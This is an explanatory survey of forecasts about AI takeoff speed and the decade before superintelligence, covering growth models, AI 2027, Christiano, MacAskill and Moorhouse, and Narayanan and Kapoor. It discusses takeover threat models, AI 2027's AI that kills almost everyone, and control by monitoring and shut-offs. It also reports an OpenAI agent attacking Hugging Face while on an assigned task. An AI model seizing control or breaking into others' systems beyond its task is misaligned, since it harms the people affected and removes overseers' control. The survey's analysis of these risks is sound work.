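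Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its simulation on the semi-endogenous growth model, economists' standard equation for how research effort produces progress as ideas get harder to find. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the research effort, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Here λ is the return to research effort, which is normally below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

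Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Growth is now about 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.871), or about 93 months, so the equation gives a runaway in under eight years.

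Most of that time passes before anything dramatic happens. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take almost six years. The next ten take about 17 months, and the ten after that a little over four months.

If β is 0.8 instead and nothing else changes, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The first thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years and the second about 80, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where λ equals β, much as it was at an average of one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

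The timing also depends on the starting speed. If AI researchers worked ten times as fast from the beginning, the first doubling would take about five weeks, and the runaway would come after nine months instead of nearly eight years. Storylines such as *AI 2027*, where everything happens within a year, need a large initial speed-up as well as favourable values of λ and β.

No software can improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software is from its limits. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 normally halves every year. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before progress levelled off. A realistic runaway would be a burst of rapid progress that eventually stops, perhaps well above human ability.

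Nobody has measured λ and β precisely. Eth and Davidson conclude from past research on algorithms that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and Houlden use a more detailed model, but both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

### Computing power and research judgement

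The equation assumes that AI does all the research and that a shortage of computing power does not slow it. Both assumptions are open to doubt. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants thought AI's growing part in research might lead to full automation and rapid acceleration. Others saw it as a mundane extension of the tools researchers already use.

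Computing power can limit the pace of AI research because researchers have to test new training methods, and a large test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If such tests took up half of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. The multiplier of 50 in *AI 2027* is possible only if the work that AI cannot shorten originally took up no more than 2 per cent of the time.

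*AI 2027* takes this problem into account. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times their speed. This equivalent of 1.5 million top coders only quadruples the rate of progress. The scenario's multipliers for later in the year also allow for scarce computing power, but they depend on a judgment about what better researchers can do with the same chips.

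Research judgement may be the harder obstacle. A model can learn to code from millions of problems with clear answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. As AI takes over the easier tasks, people will spend more of their time on the ones it does badly, and those tasks will limit how fast research moves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges this, and adds that computing power may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, people still decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what the company's coding agents produced.

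The main reply is that better judgement about which experiments to run, often called research taste, can make up for scarce computing power. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, but a researcher with better taste will choose more informative ones. The AI Futures Project expects the fastest takeoffs to come from improvements in taste alone. This requires taste to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Lifland adds that a company with an enormous AI workforce could switch to research that needs more thought and fewer chips.

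Eth and Davidson's second reply is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could do more and more of them. Greater efficiency would also shorten the months it takes to train a new model from scratch.

These replies make a runaway on existing chips plausible, but they don't show that it is likely. Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the explosion stalls until the company gets more computing power. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for timelines. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added the time needed for training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

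### Christiano's lectures and OpenAI's target

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks AI could speed up machine learning research as it has already sped up mathematics. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics that October than the field had seen in the previous decade, and called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" (BetaKit, 2026). He thought machine learning could go the same way because the two fields are a lot alike. Machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts much more attention and investment.

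Christiano expected progress to slow eventually, but saw no evidence that it would slow within four years. By then, he said, the world could have billions of AI systems that think far faster than people and outperform the best humans at everything.

Christiano spoke mainly about what this would mean for human control, and told the audience that he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over by late 2029. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped that caution would make it much lower, but still considered the risk exceptionally high. He also stressed that nobody can derive such a number from a model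 or past cases, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

He was more specific about dates in a podcast interview that month. The blogger Zvi (2026) quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, which means he thinks it will probably take longer. His reason was the feedback loop in which companies automate AI development and so rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour that goes into it. He pointed to findings from Anthropic and the evaluator METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. He also admitted that his clearest past mistake was to expect slower progress. The AI Futures Project cites an earlier essay of his as a leading argument for slow takeoff, so he has not always held his current view.

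The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to computing power. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new way to train a model usually requires an experiment that takes much more. AI could therefore have thousands of good ideas about machine learning and still have to wait for the computing power to test them.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. Its "intern" does clearly specified research tasks that people assign to it, some of which would take a skilled researcher days.

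Fortune (2026) describes the system OpenAI plans for 2028 as one that could set its own research questions, which is closer to a superhuman AI researcher. But OpenAI wants the system to work under human supervision, and has not said that it would be better than the company's best people or make them unnecessary. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target and still be some way from the second threshold.

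### Why daily life might look ordinary until late

If superintelligence arrives in December 2027, as in *AI 2027*, the decade before it began in December 2017. The superhuman coder arrives only nine months before superintelligence, when more than nine-tenths of the decade is over. The remaining thresholds all fall within those nine months, too little time for most new technology to spread.

People outside the company see even less, because OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. They first hear of Agent-4 from the leak in October. There are signs by July, when companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. But most people still have their jobs, sceptics still list things the public model cannot do, and people disagree about what is going on.

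On this view, the large changes come after superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 reaches the public by mid-2028 and new medicines appear every week. By the end of that year, factories in special economic zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 there are cures for most diseases, and most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a generous basic income, but in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

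Critics doubt that the rest would follow so fast. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts that superintelligence would convert industry faster than happened in the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It adds that a car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in about that time. These comparisons make fast growth after superintelligence easier to believe, but they give no reason to expect much of it before then.

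In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky discusses AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He is not confident that such AI would feel "on the way" long before it arrived, and he compares its development to heating water. Water that has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit is not bubbling, but someone with a thermometer can predict that it will bubble at 212. His real-world example is COVID-19. In January 2020 there were few cases and fewer deaths, and nothing in daily life suggested that schools would close and hospitals would overflow. But cases were growing exponentially, and some people worked out what that could mean.

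Karnofsky also doubts that people can judge how close advanced AI is by watching what AI can do. Computers became superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, he notes, so AI may not follow the "polite" order of taking over truck driving first, then teaching, then medicine and finally science. If AI matched the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might not reach the level of a nine-year-old until the very end. Similarly, a person who did not know how humans grow up could watch a child from birth to the age of eight without guessing that it might one day start a business or make a scientific discovery.

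Unlike the boiling point of water, the threshold for runaway AI progress is unknown. Forecasters can track computing power and the speed of AI research, but they do not know what level of either would be enough. There may be no such level if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

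## The view that science, the economy and daily life change greatly before superintelligence

If runaway self-improvement starts late or never starts, companies could spend years with AI that does most people's jobs but still needs people to improve it. During those years, hundreds of millions of people would be using the AI, governments would be arguing over it, and scientists in every field would have far more help than now. People who expect this can accept that AI research is speeding up, as long as they believe AI will become extremely useful some years before it becomes better than everyone at everything.

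### Workers before geniuses

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes such a period season by season. It was written after the *AI 2027* team asked for alternative stories. In it, AI companies make their systems reliable and able to work on long tasks by spring 2027, but the systems' raw intelligence stalls just below that of an ordinary smart person, with about 4 per cent of people still cleverer than the best models. Most jobs don't require anyone that clever, so the models can do them. AI research does, and the models barely make progress on it despite using enormous amounts of computing power.

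Other people therefore lose their jobs before AI researchers do, the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*. By summer 2027 employers have almost stopped hiring for office work. By autumn the trade schools are full, and one company has announced a humanoid robot that looks likely to take most manual jobs within a year or two. Social life changes too, because AI produces both the videos people watch and the "friends" they talk to. Teenagers spend 55 per cent more time on social media than before, and 46 per cent of people aged 25 to 30 say they have no close human friends.

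This is the most direct case for a decade of great change before superintelligence, because it explains why offices might change before research laboratories do. The explanation already looks weak in mathematics. The scenario has models struggling at the frontier of every science in 2027, but AI helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The social changes don't depend on AI struggling with research, since AI companions and hiring freezes only require AI that is good enough and cheap enough.

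### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year, because their computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and each system becomes about ten times cheaper to run. That is growth of about 2,400 per cent a year, 600 times the human rate.

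Growth in AI research makes little difference to the total at first. If AI did 0.1 per cent as much research as people do, and that figure rose 25-fold each year, it would reach 2.5 per cent after one year and 62.5 per cent after two. From then on, AI would largely determine how fast the total grew. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

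They then consider the ten years after AI catches up. In their cautious scenario, an electricity shortage has stopped training runs from getting bigger, and AI doesn't set off runaway progress in software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year. They estimate that making a century's progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow only about 600-fold.

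In the simplest form of the paper's growth model, progress depends only on the total amount of research. If research effort starts at today's level and grows fivefold a year instead of by 4 per cent, the first year brings about 2.4 years' worth of ordinary progress. The total reaches about 12 years' worth after two years, 35 after three, 71 after four and 111 after five. After ten years it is a little over 300, which agrees with the paper's figure for the cautious scenario.

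MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of runaway AI self-improvement through software at roughly even. Their argument doesn't require it, so it is more robust than scenarios that depend entirely on AI improving itself.

It is less clear that the century's worth of progress would come before superintelligence. The cautious figures are based on the assumption that companies use every improvement to run more AI researchers of human ability. A vast workforce of that kind could transform science while people still chose its goals. But companies could also use the improvements to make each researcher smarter, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people mostly use models close to the best available. Superintelligence might then arrive in the first year or two, when the calculation above gives only about a dozen years' worth of progress, and most of the decade's changes would come after the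 singularity.

### Inventions and political problems that arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be as if technology had moved at its usual speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

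They expect the real version to bring new medicines, much higher incomes and several kinds of weapon. Engineered pathogens would become easier to make. An aircraft hangar could hold enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth. Atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things by guiding individual molecules into place, could produce both cell-repairing machines and artificial viruses.

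The political problems would come just as close together. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an automated army might never refuse. Countries might race to claim resources in space before any treaty covered them. Legislators might have to decide whether AI systems have rights, such as the right to vote. Giving each copy of an AI one vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. AI advisers could help with such decisions, but elections and treaty negotiations would still take months or years.

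### Experiments, factories and approvals

The obvious objection is that research involves more than thinking. Cleverer designers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Laboratories need equipment, new products need factories, and regulators need time to examine the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, so they assume that research effort must grow 10,000-fold instead of about 1,000-fold. Even in their cautious scenario, it grows a thousand times more than that. They also argue that a shortage of experiments would justify putting far more thought into each one. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and companies could hire people, and later use robots, to run many more at once.

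The tenfold allowance is a guess, and if a step can't go faster, extra thinking won't make up for it. Their other reply is that the slowest fields don't limit the average, since a century of progress in mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics could make up for none in medicine. That may be true of the average, but it gives much less support to the idea of a visibly different world, because a century of progress in mathematics could leave hospital wards unchanged. If a drug takes ten years to test and approve, one that AI designs in the third year of the decade reaches patients after the decade is over.

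### Altman's dated steps

Sam Altman expects the change to be large but easy to get used to. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

The first two steps have happened. Agents now write most of the code at some AI companies, and the Jacobian counterexample is a new insight by any reasonable standard. The third step is not yet due, and it will be hard to judge because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. Zvi called the forecast bold in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but noted that much depended on the word "may" and on what the other words meant.

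Altman's later predictions are less precise. He expected one person to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020. By 2035, he suggested, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, or go from a breakthrough in materials to high-bandwidth links between brains and computers. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought each wonder would soon seem routine, so living through the change would feel manageable.

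He did not say which of these things would come before superintelligence. He also wrote that humanity was close to building it, so he may have expected it to produce most of the wonders of the 2030s.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that on Altman's account, people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived, which makes the account difficult to disprove. In the same article, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group proposed a stricter test of whether AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 did not meet this test, because it was pursuing a task that people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down.

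### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano proposed a numerical test for whether the world would change gradually. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this test with Bostrom's definition, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff is still quite fast, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year needs about 23 years to double.

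Christiano expected the world to pass this test because he thought "merely very powerful" AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. In a passage quoted in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he supposed that the weaker kind might raise growth to 50 per cent a year, and that AI able to raise it to 100 per cent would probably follow some years later.

The evolution of humans seems to count against Christiano's view, since our brains are fairly similar to those of chimpanzees but only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky answered that a small change in design had still produced a far more general mind, and that the same could happen with AI.

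The test also allows a more sudden change than its name suggests. The author of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* found it hard to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in economic output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply to that post imagines AI that can do any work people do and whose output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the economy grows like this:

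| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output nearly doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would be enough to pass the test. But nothing looks unusual in the first year, and the boom takes up only the last two or three years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would grow by only about 12 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which would clearly fall short of the test.

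Economic growth is still far below 19 per cent a year. If superintelligence arrives as soon as Christiano now thinks it might, growth will probably not have met his old test by then.

### Robots, longer lives and other technologies

Robots are the strongest candidate to arrive before superintelligence. Altman and *A Medium Scenario* both predict useful robots around 2027, without superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, but improving quickly. They expect people to help build the first good ones, so the change would start gradually.

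Robot prices could then fall as production grew. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price fell by about 27 per cent each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, a robot that cost $100,000 when there were 10,000 would cost about $4,000 when there were 10 million. Eventually robots could build the factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that stage to follow the explosion in research, and *AI 2027* puts it after superintelligence.

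Supporters of much longer healthy lives mostly expect them to come from advanced AI. In *AI 2027*, cures for most diseases come after superintelligence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list longer lives among the benefits of an intelligence explosion. Wood (2022), in *A year by year timeline to 2045*, places some medical advances earlier. His imagined 2030 includes the first permanent artificial heart powered entirely by the patient's body. Such a heart would be a much smaller advance than slowing ageing, and easier to test, because doctors can see at once whether a heart pumps but may need decades to learn whether a treatment adds twenty years of life.

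Whether brain interfaces come before superintelligence depends on what people want from them. They would have to come first on Vinge's amplification route, in which superintelligence is reached by enhancing human intelligence. Kurzweil made the full merging of brains and computers part of the singularity itself. Altman imagines high-bandwidth interfaces resulting from a burst of AI-assisted science.

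Brain emulation means copying a brain in enough detail to run it as software. The economist Robin Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, which would put them before superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. If that continues, AI built with machine learning will probably arrive first and may help build the emulations.

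Fusion power has no clear place in the sequence. Altman expects energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s but does not say it will come from fusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention fusion mostly as a danger, since fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. They calculate that people could produce 100 times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. A decade of great change could therefore happen without fusion, and a working fusion plant would be a poor sign that superintelligence was near.

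### Writing the decade out

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that asked for a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for every year. About 500 people or groups registered, according to The Millennium Project (2022), whose own team came fourth. The institute chose 20 finalists from the 144 teams that finished an entry.

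The entries agree on a good deal because the rules required it. Each had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and was transforming the world "sector by sector". The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance, with no major war or global catastrophe before then. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* explains that the organisers imposed these assumptions so that entrants would concentrate on how to avoid these disasters while AGI was arriving.

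The finalists' entries differed widely where the rules left a choice. Wagner describes several in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In his own, governments first learn to make better decisions through prediction markets and then cooperate to build superintelligence safely. In another, specialised AI transforms the world while AGI has hardly any practical effect. A Kenyan team replaced today's countries with "digital nations". In the winning entry, an AI-designed pill greatly extends life and eliminates most diseases. In a second-place entry, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a single central AGI governs the whole world.

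These were not forecasts, and the Future of Life Institute told entrants that they need not choose the most probable future. One prizewinner later said on the institute's podcast that AGI would probably develop much more slowly than in the winning story. The writer also thought it "extremely contrived" that people would handle AGI well even at the story's pace.

The rules also let entrants choose when AGI arrived, up to 2040. The working notes for one entry, *World Building Contest*, assume that someone announces it in late 2026. The decade before AGI therefore starts in 2016 in that entry, but could start as late as 2030 in another.

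## The view that AI spreads slowly and no final decade can be recognised

The scenarios so far all describe the years before an endpoint, and some critics doubt there will be one. These critics expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but electricity changed the world over several generations, and nobody can say exactly when the old way of life ended. If AI spreads the same way, no decade will stand out as the last one before a break, even in hindsight.

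Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, with people in control throughout. This is their median outcome, though they give no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what 2027 will look like, and that they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also think the idea of AGI is so imprecise that people may be unable to recognise it even after a company has built it.

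### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to a changed society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Narayanan's World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) illustrates the stages with software:

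| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much they help users | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person or team | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

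Progress in the first stage can be extremely fast when a computer can practise alone. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after three hours of training against itself, as Steve Newman notes in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads. Products can also perform worse in use than in development. The medical software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

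Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is different from using it. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

They expect the last stage to be the slowest. In his July 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan described how factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced it with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they realised they could send power anywhere in the building and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they trained and hired workers. This took 40 years. Some institutions take even longer to change.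 Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

Slow adoption could also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Much of what a company knows is secret or unwritten, so developers can teach it to AI only after the company starts using AI. Developers would then have to wait for people to put one generation of models to work before they could build the next. This part of the argument bears most directly on a singularity, but it is least convincing for programming and mathematics, where developers can check many of the answers by computer instead of waiting for customers.

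### Why they find superintelligence a poor guide

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because people often treat intelligence and power as the same thing. People today have almost the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more control over their surroundings, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. A very intelligent machine would have only as much power as people gave it, and they could limit that power with monitoring, automatic shut-offs and simpler AI systems that supervise it.

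Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few important tasks at which a machine could leave people far behind, as it has in chess. Many outcomes depend partly on chance, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Nobody, however clever, can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average, and they believe trained people are already close to the equivalent limit in much of real life. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

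Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts of elections, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on training, data and tools as well as biology. That is true, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. Their reply also makes their prediction harder to test, because they expect AI to improve the human teams too. If both sides use AI, a contest could end in a draw even if the AI did most of the forecasting.

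Mathematics suggests that more tasks resemble chess than they expected. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in October 2026, allowing an average of about three hours of computing per problem. People had worked on some of these problems for decades, so human limits clearly mattered there. Predicting elections and making business decisions may still be different, because nobody can check an answer until events have happened.

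### What they have said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect change to take decades, but their argument now relies less on the weaknesses of AI. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. By June 2026, when they published *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, coding agents were writing much of the code, and they argued that this mattered less than people thought.

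They compare a software engineer's work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then check the result and take responsibility for it. AI mostly speeds up the middle layer, the coding. Studies cited in the essay found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on it. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, developers would therefore work 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that the outer layers had, if anything, grown to fill the time saved. The number of software engineers employed by companies was still growing, though more slowly than before.

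This is good evidence against the idea that a profession disappears once AI can do its best-known task. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can also decide what to build and check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone will not remove people from that work, because it requires a deep understanding of the business and someone accountable. The need for an accountable person may well last, since a customer cannot sue or dismiss a model, but understanding a business seems more like something AI could learn.

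Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed more. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it, but said AI researchers were nowhere close. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan moved the condition to the front of the argument, saying the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and giving self-improvement as the example. He added that he was not losing sleep over the possibility.

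In a note that September, Narayanan predicted no sudden break even if AI could do every task in most office jobs. People would give AI anything they understood well enough to specify, and keep the work between those tasks. He counted on this human bottleneck to keep people in control, and warned that "full" recursive self-improvement could remove it. He therefore called a closed loop of AI building AI a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He still doubted that such a loop would produce superintelligence, because he thought the main obstacles lay outside the AI. His forecast is unchanged, but he now names a recognisable event that could end people's control over AI.

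### Kelly's argument about the bend in the curve

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, questioned whether anyone could identify the last decade before the singularity on a graph. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), he argued that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it.

Suppose that computing power doubles every two years. It then grows 32-fold in any ten years, so a ten-year graph that ends today starts at about 3 per cent of its final height and reaches half that height only two years before the end. The line looks almost flat and then shoots upwards. A ten-year graph ending in 1980 or 2050 would have exactly the same shape, so each generation can look at an ordinary graph and believe that it is living just before the steep part. The bend comes from the scale, and the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling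 the same height.

Kelly is right about pure exponentials. Steady doubling contains no special date, which is why Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get 2045.

The argument fails for curves on which each doubling takes less time than the last. In the earlier example of AI improving its own software, each doubling took 0.87 times as long as the one before. On that curve, the time left is always about 7.75 times the length of the next doubling. Someone who knew the curve and saw that the next doubling would take three months could work out that less than two years remained. So some generations really are closer to the bend than others. Real growth would level off before becoming infinite, but it could still pass through an unmistakable burst. The shortening would be hard to notice early, because small measurement errors could easily hide the difference between a doubling that takes 12 months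 and one that takes 10.4.

Kelly's argument also does not cover events. The growth curve of a savings account that earns 5 per cent a year has no bend, but on some particular day the account will contain enough to buy a house. Similarly, steady improvement could one day produce the first superhuman AI researcher. People might argue about the exact day, and outsiders might hear about it months later, but the ten years before it would be a definite period.

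Kelly also argues against "thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Even a brilliant AI, he argues, would need generations of experiments on living things before it could make anyone immortal. He expects people to keep waiting for the singularity after superhuman AI arrives, and to realise much later that it had already come. If he is right, people could identify the last decade before superhuman AI only in hindsight.

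### Nordmann's critique and a forecast of slow progress

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the whole way of thinking behind the singularity in *Singular Simplicity*, which IEEE Spectrum published in 2008. He thought believers were too impressed by extrapolated trends and wanted the singularity's promises too much to examine them properly. He also thought speculation about uploaded minds and superintelligent machines drew moral attention away from the present. His 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology had described how this happens. A writer begins by asking what would follow if some remarkable technology became possible, and ends up treating that remote possibility as something society must deal with now.

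That criticism is strong against anyone who treats a smooth curve as a guarantee, but weaker against forecasters who give each step a probability, because people reasonably prepare for unlikely events that would do great harm. Some problems that seemed remote in 2008 also exist now, including AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

Slow progress can still end in a sudden break. In *A Bear Case* (2025), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis predicted that none of the known methods would lead to AGI. Larger models would keep improving, but by less each time. Training models by rewarding correct answers would make them reliable at some tasks, but the skill would not spread far beyond problems whose answers are easy to check. Ruthenis thought someone would probably find a better approach in the 2030s, and that it would by default kill everyone within a year. If this forecast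 is right, people will see disappointing AI for most of the final decade and have little reason to worry.

The forecast seemed accurate at first, since many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in August 2025. Later results have fit it less well. Besides the 90 problems that OpenAI solved, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Zvi reported in *AI #196* in November 2026. Ruthenis can fairly say that the forecast allowed for success here because proofs are easy to check. But advances this large are hard to reconcile with models that improve less and less. We don't yet know whether the same training will work as well in fields without quick, clear answers.

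Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up better against these results, because they never based it on a limit to what AI can do. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Most news about AI therefore doesn't test their argument. It could be undermined if workplaces and institutions changed much faster than they did for earlier technologies, or if AI improved itself in a process that people no longer directed.

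### Could AI remove the delays?

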